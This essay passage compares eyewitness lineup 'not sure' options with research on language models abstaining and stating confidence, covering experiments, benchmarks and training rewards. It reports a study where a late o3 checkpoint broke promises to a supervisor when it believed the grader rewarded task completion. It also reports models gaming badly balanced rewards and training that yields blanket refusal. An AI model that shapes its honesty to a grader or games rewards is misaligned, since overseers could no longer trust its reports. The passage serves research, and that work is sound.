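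Steve Charman and a student had earlier found a benefit from a "not sure" option in a replication, and Charman then ran much larger experiments. *Testing a 'not sure' instruction to reduce the harmful impact* (Charman, 2025) describes one with 2,137 people online. Participants identified two of the four culprits no better than chance, so Charman dropped everyone who had seen those two, leaving 1,097 people. About 12% of those given the option used it, and they reported poorer memories than the rest. AUROC, which here measures how well witnesses' responses separate culprits from innocent people, was 0.58 without the option and 0.57 with it.

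Some of these participants also heard a common police instruction that the culprit's appearance might have changed since the crime. This instruction makes witnesses more willing to choose, and Charman hoped that the "not sure" option would counteract it. The option did not significantly reduce picks from culprit-absent lineups, and among witnesses who heard the instruction, correct identifications fell from 31% to 14%.

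In Charman's other large experiment, 2,097 Black and White participants watched a man of their own or the other race steal a laptop. They performed much better this time, and Charman could use all the data.

| | Own race, no option | Own race, "not sure" option | Other race, no option | Other race, "not sure" option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked someone from a culprit-absent lineup | 44% | 50% | 60% | 51% |
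| Picked someone, all lineups | 57% | 59% | 69% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The option to abstain reduced mistaken picks when the culprit was of a different race from the witness. AUROC also rose in these cases, but the increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The option showed no sign of a benefit when the culprit and witness were of the same race. Over the whole experiment, AUROC was 0.71 without the option and 0.73 with it, not a significant difference.

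In the table, about 19% of the witnesses who had the option said "not sure", but the share who picked someone fell by only about 4 percentage points on average. So roughly four in five of those who said "not sure" would probably have rejected the lineup anyway. Saying "not sure" instead of rejecting the lineup gives an innocent suspect no extra protection, which may explain why the option did so little.

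### Clark's trade-off and the problem of lucky guesses

In *Costs and Benefits of Eyewitness Identification Reform* (2012), Steven Clark found only one reform that reduced mistaken identifications without also reducing some correct ones. On this evidence, a "not sure" option that reduces both is like most other reforms.

Critics objected to the way Clark counted the correct identifications lost to reforms. *Eyewitness Identification Reforms* (2012) argues that when a suggestive procedure leads a witness to the culprit, the result should not count as a correct identification. On this view, a reform that prevents such identifications loses nothing legitimate. Clark (2012), in *Eyewitness Identification Reform*, replied that neither researchers nor policymakers had given the lost identifications enough consideration.

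Simple arithmetic supports part of the critics' case. Suppose 100 witnesses with no memory of the culprit view fair six-person lineups that include him, and another 100 such witnesses view lineups with an innocent suspect in his place. If they all guess, about 17 in each group will pick the suspect. An option to abstain that removed only these guesses would prevent about 17 mistaken identifications and lose about 17 correct ones. The lost identifications would have been worthless as evidence, because witnesses who guess pick an innocent suspect just as often.

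A fall in correct identifications therefore does not prove that an option is unselective. But lucky guesses cannot explain every lost identification. In Charman's first large experiment, correct identifications fell by 17 points among witnesses who heard the appearance instruction, but picks from culprit-absent lineups did not fall significantly. If the instruction had only stopped people from guessing, those picks should have fallen too.

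*Eyewitness Identification and the Accuracy of the Criminal Justice System*, by Clark, Benjamin and colleagues, uses signal detection theory to treat how well a procedure distinguishes guilty from innocent suspects separately from how serious each kind of error is. Experiments can measure the first, but how many guilty people a society should let go to protect one innocent person is a matter of values. A police force might reasonably want more cautious witnesses even if they are no better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. Charman makes a similar point in favor of the option to abstain, because it sometimes made witnesses choose someone less often and did not measurably harm their ability to distinguish guilty from innocent suspects.

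### Why the witness studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Weber and Perfect measured selective accuracy, or whether witnesses who made a decision were more often right. The later studies tested whether witnesses separated culprits from innocent people better across all levels of confidence. An option that only screens out hesitant answers can improve the first measure without changing the second, so both sets of results could be correct.

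Sample size also matters. Weber and Perfect had 859 witnesses in their two experiments, while Charman and the 2021 showup study had nearly 6,000 usable participants combined. Small experiments produce more extreme results in both directions, and journals are more likely to publish the favorable ones. Clark showed this pattern for sequential lineups in slides for the National Academies. In published tests, correct identifications fell by 10 percentage points and mistaken ones by 25. The tradeoff was much worse in unpublished tests, where correct identifications fell by 17 points and mistaken ones by 19.

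How police present the option may also matter. Charman's pilot study, with 322 students, found an effect like Weber and Perfect's. Among people who saw culprit-absent lineups, 47% of those without the option picked someone, compared with 26% of those who simply had a button for it. But when the experimenter also mentioned the option beforehand, 43% picked someone. Charman treated the gap between 26% and 43% as chance, which it may be (p = 0.066). Charman then used the button together with the advance instruction in both large experiments, so if the gap was real, they tested the less effective way of presenting the option.

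The larger studies still deserve more weight. They suggest that witnesses who say "not sure" tend to have poorer memories, but that offering the option does little to help police tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. Charman finds this reassuring for old cases, because an identification made without an explicit "not sure" option is probably just as reliable as one made with it.

### What GPT-4o declined to answer

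Experiments on models can test selectivity more directly, because researchers can give a model the same questions with and without an option to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o and three other models, all much less capable than the best current ones. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. For example, one question asked who had won an engineering award in 2010 and offered the right name, two wrong names and "Golden Gate".

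In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four options. The researchers read each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the options and rescaled it to match the model's accuracy on 1,000 other questions. In a separate run, they showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

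Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's token-probability confidence, which means that confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about nine times in ten. That figure comes from the stage where they rescaled the confidence, while their supplement gives 0.75 for the 1,000 questions in the main experiment. Chance differences between two sets of 1,000 questions are very unlikely to explain such a large gap, so they may have calculated the two figures differently.

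In the second phase, the models received the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its selective accuracy was therefore 69.1%, only about five points higher than when it had to answer every question. The table compares this result with other ways of declining the same number of questions.

| Policy, for 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
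|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 637 | 363 | 64% |
| Decline 566 at random | 276 | 158 | 64% |
| What GPT-4o did | 300 | 134 | 69% |
| Strict threshold, if AUROC is 0.75 | about 356 | about 78 | 82% |
| Strict threshold, if AUROC is 0.90 | about 408 | about 26 | 94% |
| Decline only would-be errors first | 434 | 0 | 100% |

The strict-threshold rows are estimates. They assume that GPT-4o gives the same answers as in the first phase, that it answers exactly the 434 questions on which it was most confident, and that its confidence in right answers and its confidence in wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The 82% estimate is safer because it uses the AUROC for the questions GPT-4o actually faced. Even by that estimate, GPT-4o achieved less than a third of the improvement that its confidence made possible.

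Assuming its answers stayed the same between phases, GPT-4o withheld 337 right answers and avoided 229 errors by abstaining. Some answers did change, since the option it chose in the first phase remained its top-ranked option of the four in only 82% of cases. Even so, GPT-4o clearly became much more cautious and only slightly more selective.

The other models showed the same pattern to different degrees. The last column uses the same assumptions as before and each model's AUROC on the test questions.

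| Model | Accuracy with no option to abstain | Share declined | Selective accuracy | Estimate for a strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 82% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 78% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 60% |

All four models did better than random abstention, but achieved at most about half of the possible gain. DeepSeek had the highest selective accuracy mainly because it answered fewer than one question in five. Gemma had little to gain from abstaining because its confidence predicted its accuracy poorly (AUROC 0.63).

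### Why the models wasted part of their confidence

GPT-4o's confidence influenced whether it abstained, and predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. When confidence rose by 10 percentage points, the chance of abstaining fell by about 12 points. But GPT-4o sometimes answered and sometimes abstained at the same level of confidence, which it would not have done with a strict threshold. The researchers estimate that it abstained half the time at 77% confidence. Their estimates imply that it still abstained about a quarter of the time at 97%, and answered about a quarter of the time at 57%.

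GPT-4o also seems to have relied on a poorer signal, its verbal confidence. This helped predict which questions it declined, even after the researchers accounted for its token probabilities, but it barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.55). The other three models showed the same pattern. A person who trusts a vague feeling of doubt over better evidence would similarly lose right answers.

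The instructions may have made the models abstain more often and less selectively than a neutral instruction would have. They told the models that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct answer. An abstention may therefore have meant "none of these is right" rather than "I don't know". Police face the same ambiguity when a witness picks no one from a lineup. The experiment's results thus mix honest abstention with responses to a false warning.

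### Changing a model's confidence from the inside

The link between confidence and abstention in the second phase was only a correlation. To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's activations. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, including 25 on which it strongly preferred answering to abstaining and 25 on which it preferred answering only weakly. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave them a pattern they could add to Gemma's activations to raise confidence or subtract to lower it.

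In a later test on 500 other questions, Gemma declined 66.5% at the strongest setting for low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest setting for high confidence. Selective accuracy, the share of answered questions it got right, changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

Gemma was only slightly more selective when it answered fewer questions. For every 1,000 questions, it answered 335 at the low setting, where it was most cautious, and got about 198 (59%) right. At the high setting, it answered 930 and got about 499 right. The 595 extra answers were therefore right about 51% of the time. Under the assumptions in the tables above, a strict threshold would have raised accuracy at the low setting to about 68%.

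The researchers attribute about two thirds of the effect to changes in confidence and a quarter to changes in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. But they chose the 50 questions partly by how much probability Gemma gave to abstaining, so the pattern they extracted may include a general readiness to pick the fifth option as well as low confidence in the answer. The result is good evidence that they found an internal control for abstention, but weaker evidence that the control tracks whether Gemma is right.

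In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models how sure they had to be to answer, with thresholds from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but the accuracy of its answers rose by only about one percentage point for every ten points of threshold. It was also too cautious, declining half the time at a threshold of only 46% when its confidence was 80%.

Gemma hardly responded to the same instructions, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. With that wording, Gemma abstained more often as the threshold rose. A developer who had tried only the first version might have concluded that Gemma could not follow a threshold.

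### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

In the experiments so far, models could decline before giving an answer. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, instead made 20 models answer first, then asked them to keep or withdraw the answer and to say whether they would bet on it. The method adapts Koriat and Goldsmith's work on what people leave out of a report. The battery's 524 items cover subjects such as learning made-up words, understanding irony and comparing numbers.

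Cacioli's main measure, the withdraw delta, is the share of wrong answers that a model withdraws minus the share of right answers that it withdraws. A model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right answers has a delta of 40 points. Random withdrawal gives a delta of zero. In the previous experiment, GPT-4o declined about 63% of the questions it had got wrong and 53% of those it had got right, which would be a delta of 10 points.

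| Profile | Definition | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket confidence | Keeps at least 95% of answers | Four Gemini models and Qwen 80B Think |
| Blanket withdrawal | Keeps at most 10% of answers | DeepSeek R1 |
| Selective sensitivity | Delta of at least 15 points | Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (39), Claude Haiku 4.5 (32) and GPT-5.4 (28) |

The remaining six models did not fit any profile overall. DeepSeek R1 was the strangest, withdrawing between 91% and 99% of its answers although nearly all of them were right. By contrast, 17 of the 20 models got all six trick questions about made-up words wrong, yet kept every answer and bet on every one.

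Across the models, accuracy was nearly unrelated to self-monitoring, with a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and the withdraw delta. Cacioli describes the two rankings as largely inverted, which would mean that self-monitoring tended to get worse as accuracy improved. Some pairs of models do fit that description. GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy and ninth for self-monitoring, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth and second.

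The profiles are not robust. Each model answered each item only once, and moving the cutoffs by five percentage points changes the classification of nine or ten of the 20 models. The best models also made so few mistakes that some deltas depend on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a delta of 93 points on the number tasks, but it got about 98% of the 88 items right, so the delta depends on how it handled two errors. Without those tasks, its average delta would fall from 39 to 26.

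How readily a model withdraws answers also affects its delta. Two models might discriminate equally well, with the bell curves of confidence for right and wrong answers 1.5 standard deviations apart in both. If one withdraws 23% of its right answers and 77% of its wrong ones, its delta is 54. If the other withdraws only 0.5% and 14%, its delta is just under 14. Cacioli's cutoff would call only the first model selective.

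In the last part of the battery, models chose how to respond before answering. A direct answer earned full credit if it was right, an answer with a hint earned half credit, and declining earned a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli interprets as a failure to adjust their strategy. But under these rules, answering directly is the best choice whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, so answering nearly everything directly may have been the right choice.

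### What a low guessing rate can hide

Many developers now compare their models on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis (2025), the independent firm that runs the test, wrote roughly 6,000 factual questions and reports three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The index adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained, so it is really a measure of guessing.

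These rates differ widely between leading models. The firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). When Argon lacks the right answer, it almost always abstains, whereas Astra usually guesses. This difference matters to users who fear a wrong answer more than a missing one.

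But the rate leaves out the right answers a model withholds. The next table shows three hypothetical models that would each get 500 of 1,000 questions right if they had to answer them all.

| Imaginary model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines nearly all its would-be errors | 500 | 20 | 480 | 4% | 96% |
| Declines nearly everything at random | 38 | 38 | 924 | 4% | 50% |
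| Declines some of its would-be errors and nothing else | 500 | 295 | 205 | 59% | 63% |

The first two models have the same guessing rate, although one chooses very well what to decline and the other chooses at random. The third has a rate of 59%, yet it declines only questions it would have got wrong. So the figures for Astra and Argon show that Argon is more cautious, but not which model is better at recognising its own errors.

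On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest guessing rate, at 1%. A model that small probably knows few of the answers, and it could reach 1% by declining to answer almost every question.

The measures are easier to interpret together. On the same leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43. The index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered about 24% of all the questions wrongly and declined the remaining 9%. Its selective accuracy was about 74% and its index was within a point of the highest listed, even though its guessing rate was about 73%, which sounds alarming by itself.

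Changes between versions of a model are just as hard to interpret from the guessing rate alone. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 3 Pro led in both accuracy and the index despite a guessing rate of 88%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 points lower. Yet in Cacioli's battery, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97% of its answers, whether they were right or wrong. It seems to decline some factual questions at the start but rarely withdraw an answer it has already given, though the two tests also cover very different things.

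### Measures that belong together

Each of the common measures has a weakness that a developer could exploit, even by accident.

| Measure | How a model can score well without recognising its errors |
|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | Guess every time |
| Coverage | Answer everything |
| Guessing rate | Decline nearly everything |
| Selective accuracy | Answer only a few very easy questions |

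A developer should therefore report the shares of questions that a model got right, got wrong and declined, since all four measures can be calculated from them. To compare two models fairly, the developer also needs their selective accuracy at the same coverage, or AUROC, which does not depend on a single threshold. The report should also include the instructions, because a model should decline more often when they deduct nine points for an error than when they deduct one. Gemma's response to a paraphrase shows how much the wording alone can change the result.

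Researchers can learn what a model would have said on the questions it declined only by making it guess. On four-option questions, GPT-4o had been right on about 60% of those it later declined, compared with 69% of those it answered. When researchers at OpenAI told GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA, about 9% of its extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had given freely. GPT-5-mini was far better at choosing what to decline, though part of the difference comes from the format, because SimpleQA's questions are open and guesses at them are right much less often than guesses among four options.

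Lineup researchers can do the same by asking a witness who says "not sure" to choose anyway, as Perfect and Weber did. They also need to count "not sure" separately from "he isn't there" and report how often each response came from culprit-present and culprit-absent lineups. Police can also record the two responses separately, but they can't safely ask for a forced choice, because a witness who picks a real suspect by guessing may come to believe the guess.

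## Whether training can reward abstention and keep confidence truthful

A police officer who says "good" after a lineup can inflate a witness's confidence in their choice. Training can change how a language model expresses confidence in every answer it gives, because it reinforces the kinds of answers a grader scores highly. Unlike a user's remark, the effects of training carry over into new conversations.

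Unlike police, developers know the right answers in advance, so they can reward a model for expressing doubt when its answer would be wrong. But the model may learn to say what its grader rewards without learning to report how likely it is to be right. Its behavior would look the same in either case as long as the grader is accurate and the questions resemble those in training.

### How graded answers can make a model overconfident

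Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices and then scores the answers of the model being trained. Raters often cannot check the facts, so a confident tone can lead them to choose a wrong answer. If they regularly prefer "It was signed in 1648" to "I think it was signed in 1648", the model will learn to drop the hedge whether or not the date is right. In 2025 Jixuan Leng and colleagues reported that reward models tended to give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of the answers' quality.

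OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an early sign of the problem. After the first stage of training, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to answers on a multiple-choice test closely matched its accuracy. After the later stages, which included RLHF, they matched much less closely. This result covers only one old model's token probabilities, and it doesn't show which part of the later training caused the decline.

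More recent evidence on RLHF is mixed. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RLHF to train a version of Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. When the model answered from memory, its wrong answers on CRAG fell from 45% to 35%. On Natural Questions, a set it had not trained on, wrong answers rose from 49% to 61% and right answers fell from 44% to 23%. But when the model could consult retrieved documents, RLHF slightly reduced errors on average and increased right answers.

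Overconfidence has causes other than human raters. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of rewarding small models that had to answer a question and state their confidence. Models rewarded only for right answers tended to be the most overconfident. Their reward did not depend on the confidence they stated, so training did not encourage them to state it accurately.

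### Models that follow the grader's preferences

Psychologists worry that witnesses may choose a photograph based on an officer's expression. A model can similarly learn to do whatever its grader rewards rather than what its developer intended. This is hard to detect because the two are normally the same.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could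 finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often the copies broke that promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader would reward. The researchers found a similar trend in trivial coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They used documents because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test and then do what the tester seems to want.

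The experiment did not measure confidence or abstention, and safety training might have changed the result. But it suggests how rewarding honest doubt could fail. A model that hedges because it predicts a reward for hedging may stop when it predicts a reward for bold answers. Developers cannot fully reproduce blind lineup administration, because the scores show the model what the grader prefers.

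### Scoring abstentions separately from errors

The simplest remedy is to score abstentions differently from wrong answers. In TruthRL, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1. Training samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score higher, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on such questions. If the group includes a right answer, that answer scores highest, so the model becomes more likely to answer. When Wei and colleagues gave abstentions and wrong answers the same score, the model almost stopped abstaining.

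They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG and tested it on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives the model's results before and after training when it answered from memory.

| Question set | Right answers, of all questions | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 40%, then 39% | 85%, then 55% | 47%, then 70% |
| Natural Questions | 44%, then 44% | 93%, then 75% | 47%, then 59% |
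| HotpotQA | 34%, then 33% | 88%, then 52% | 39%, then 64% |
| MuSiQue | 11%, then 8% | 75%, then 24% | 14%, then 34% |

The model gave almost as many right answers as before and far fewer wrong ones, even on datasets it had not trained on, which is much better than abstaining at random. But it did not fully adjust its caution to the hardest dataset, MuSiQue. Only a third of its answers there were right, although a one-point penalty for wrong answers implies that it should answer only when it has at least a 50% chance of being right.

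Some of the improvement came from better answers. On questions that name the possible answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", the share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 17%. Abstentions rose by only 4 percentage points, while right answers rose from about 50% to 69%. A developer who saw only the fall in errors could easily overestimate how much the model's self-knowledge had improved.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) used the same kind of reward but varied the penalty for errors, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate copy of a small Qwen model for each penalty and tested the copies on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions.

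| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11.4% | nearly 100% | 89% |
| 1 | 88% | 6.3% | 94% | 93% |
| 10 | 63% | 2.8% | 66% | 96% |

Raising the penalty for an error from 0 to 1 removed about five errors for every right answer lost. Raising it from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for every error removed, which is worthwhile if an error deducts ten points but not if it deducts one. The researchers report the same trade-off on medical questions, including a test that the models had not trained on.

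They also trained smaller models on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The models that learned selective abstention declined 60% to 95% of the hard puzzles and about 5% to 15% of the easy ones. The model trained with a penalty of 1 had evidently been declining many puzzles it could solve. When the researchers kept asking it until it answered, up to 64 times, its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%.

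A single model that could adjust its caution to a stated penalty would be more useful than several copies with fixed levels of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by including the penalty in each question. The model's abstention rate rose with the penalty, but only by 8 percentage points over the whole range of penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies.

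### Why training can produce blanket refusal

In the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 20 avoided every error by declining every puzzle.

Training a model on examples of abstention can also make it answer fewer questions correctly on unfamiliar material. R-Tuning, an older method, identifies questions that a model gets wrong and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. Wei and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, marking a question as unknown if the model failed it 256 times in a row. Before this training, the model solved 83% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Afterwards it declined 91% of them and solved 2%. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) reports that R-Tuning cut the share of school science questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly from 65% to 15%. The share fell only from 49% to 41% on the kind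 of questions used in training.

Reinforcement learning can cause blanket refusal for a different reason. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem to how the algorithm learns, which is by comparing a model's attempts at the same problem. Once nearly every attempt is an abstention, nearly every attempt earns the same score, so the algorithm has almost no differences to learn from and the model keeps abstaining. This can happen even if answering would earn more.

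Their alternative, GracefulRL, changes what the algorithm maximises. If *c* is the credit for abstaining, on a scale where an error earns 0 and a right answer earns 1, the goal for each problem is:

(1 − *c*) × log(chance of a right answer) + *c* × log(chance of making no error)

As the chance of a right answer approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit. So even when a model nearly always abstains, training still pushes it strongly to attempt an answer.

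Arora and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters at five levels of *c*, each paired with an instruction such as "be very optimistic" or "avoid guessing". On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the model answered wrongly 79.1% of the time under the most optimistic instruction and 8.9% under the most cautious. Its share of right answers was only 3.1 percentage points lower under the most cautious instruction. So one model can respond strongly to instructions about caution, although the one that Mohamadi and colleagues trained did not.

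However, the model did not follow its threshold exactly. At the most cautious level, abstaining earned 0.8, so an answer was worth giving only if it was more than 80% likely to be right. The figures imply that at most two thirds of the model's answers were right. The new goal itself may be part of the reason. For a problem the model would solve one time in five, the formula is highest when the model answers a quarter of the time, even though always abstaining would earn more points.

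Some of the model's caution also carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, which includes unanswerable questions about history, medicine and geography, its score for abstaining at the right times rose from 0.47 to 0.68 as the instructions called for more caution. A comparable model without this training scored 0.59.

### Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

A three-way reward teaches a model when to answer but doesn't require it to output a confidence. Mehul Damani and colleagues developed a reward that does, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the reward is that score minus the square of the difference between the score and *q*.

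Suppose the answer has a probability *p* of being right. If it is right, the model earns 1 − (1 − *q*)². If it is wrong, the model earns −*q*². Its average reward is therefore:

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model can change *q*, and the last term lowers its reward unless *q* equals *p*. It therefore does best by stating the true probability, which gives an average reward of *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right gives an average reward of 0.49, compared with 0.16 for an answer with a 40% chance.

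The two parts of the reward need to be balanced. Without the point for a right answer, the model could get a higher reward by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, which would be perfectly calibrated but useless. The table shows the average reward for stating confidence honestly under three versions of the rule. The absurd answer gets 0 under all three.

| Chance that the best answer is right | RLCR | RLCR with the squared penalty doubled | Squared penalty only |
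|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.24 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.21 |

If the penalty is doubled, the absurd answer earns more whenever the best answer is less than 50% likely to be right. Tan, Lin and colleagues found that models exploit such rules. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on questions with some of the supporting documents removed. On the hardest questions, its accuracy was 21% when they rewarded only right answers, 20% with the RLCR reward and 10% with the doubled penalty. With the squared penalty alone, accuracy was almost zero on every set of questions. Some models replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

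Doubling the penalty did no visible harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to almost zero on another. One successful trial therefore does not show that a badly balanced reward is safe. RLCR, a sound reward, improved calibration. On the first set of problems, the model trained with it was well calibrated and about as accurate as the model rewarded only for right answers.

Rewards for accurate confidence are closely related to penalties for errors. Stating 70% confidence is in effect the same as answering if the threshold for answering is below 70% and abstaining if it is higher. Tan, Lin and colleagues show that one can build a sound confidence reward by adding up the scores a model would get at every possible threshold. The RLCR reward is such a sum, with more weight on the lower thresholds. In principle, a developer could therefore train a model once and choose the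 threshold later.

In practice, models trained directly to abstain have done better so far. Mohamadi and colleagues compared a model trained with Reinforced Hesitation to one trained in the style of RLCR, with a cutoff to decide which of its answers to keep. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation did better when they did. Arora and colleagues also got more right answers and fewer errors from GracefulRL than from RLCR with a cutoff. Both groups tested their own methods on small models, so an independent comparison could turn out differently.

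*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of reward. It adds a squared penalty based on token probabilities and adjusts the reward for abstaining to each question. Suppose a model tries a question eight times, abstains twice, and gets one answer right and five wrong. Under the default settings, each abstention earns about 0.44 points, because the model would probably fail. If it instead gets five right and one wrong, each abstention loses the same amount, which discourages the model from declining questions it can answer. The method reduced calibration error by an average of 31% across two models and three sets of questions.

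An and Xu reward a model for saying "sure" when at least half of ten sampled answers agree with the one it gave, and "unsure" otherwise. This method generalised better than R-Tuning, and Llama 3 8B still answered 52% of the school science questions correctly. But this reward alone would teach the model to say "sure" about errors it repeats every time. An and Xu add a separate reward for right answers, partly to stop the model from earning reward by repeating one wrong answer.

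### Leaving the decision to a separate program

Developers can instead let the model answer every question and have a separate program, called a selector, decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried both approaches with Qwen3-14B. They trained some copies by reinforcement learning to answer or abstain. For the selector, they trained another copy on 8,000 question-and-answer pairs to judge whether an answer was right, then used separate questions to adjust its confidence. They tested at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the reinforcement learning had not used. The table averages results over both thresholds.

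| Method | Coverage on TriviaQA | Selective accuracy on TriviaQA | Coverage on NQ-Open | Selective accuracy on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79% | 57% | 57% | 26% |
| Best version with reinforcement learning | 28% | 78% | 10% | 52% |
| Original model's own confidence, with a cutoff | 20% | 77% | 11% | 36% |
| Trained selector, with a cutoff | 31% | 86% | 10% | 57% |

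On TriviaQA, the selector showed more answers than filtering by the original model's confidence did, and more of them were right. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where only two of 2,000 answers passed the filter based on the original model's confidence. The selector also took far less computing time than reinforcement learning.

The selector transferred poorly to NQ-Open, a set of factual questions it was not trained on. Only 57% of the answers it showed were right, below even the lower threshold, so it would have scored better by showing nothing. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79. Because its calibration worsened more than its discrimination, developers may need to readjust a selector for each new kind of question.

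The experiment is a weak test of reinforcement learning. Each run used only 504 questions, and the results varied so much between runs that the researchers could not tell which versions had helped.

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, across three models and three sets of factual questions. It compares methods at the same coverage and separates errors reduced by giving better answers from errors reduced by better choosing which answers to withhold.

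TruthRL made fewer errors than a selector applied to the original model, but it was no better at choosing which questions to decline. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model had got 84% wrong. The figure was 85% for a selector based on semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among sampled answers. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from improved answers, so the researchers trained the models only to answer correctly, then added a selector. The table shows each method's average error rate on the questions it answered, when it answered the same share of questions as TruthRL.

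| Method | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Original model with a selector based on semantic entropy | 31.3% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% |
| Model trained for accuracy, with a selector based on semantic entropy | 27.4% |
| Model trained for accuracy, with a selector based on its activations | 26.0% |

The best combination beat TruthRL by about one percentage point here and by an average of 1.5 points across three versions of TruthRL. It won 17 of 27 comparisons, so the two approaches are close. The selector's clearer advantage is that a developer can change its threshold at any time. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

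A selector also makes it easier to keep the pressure to please a grader from affecting confidence, because developers can train the model to answer well without rewarding it for sounding sure. But users see only the answers the selector accepts. Unless the system also shows the selector's confidence, they cannot tell an answer that barely passed from one that is almost certainly right.

### When the grader is wrong

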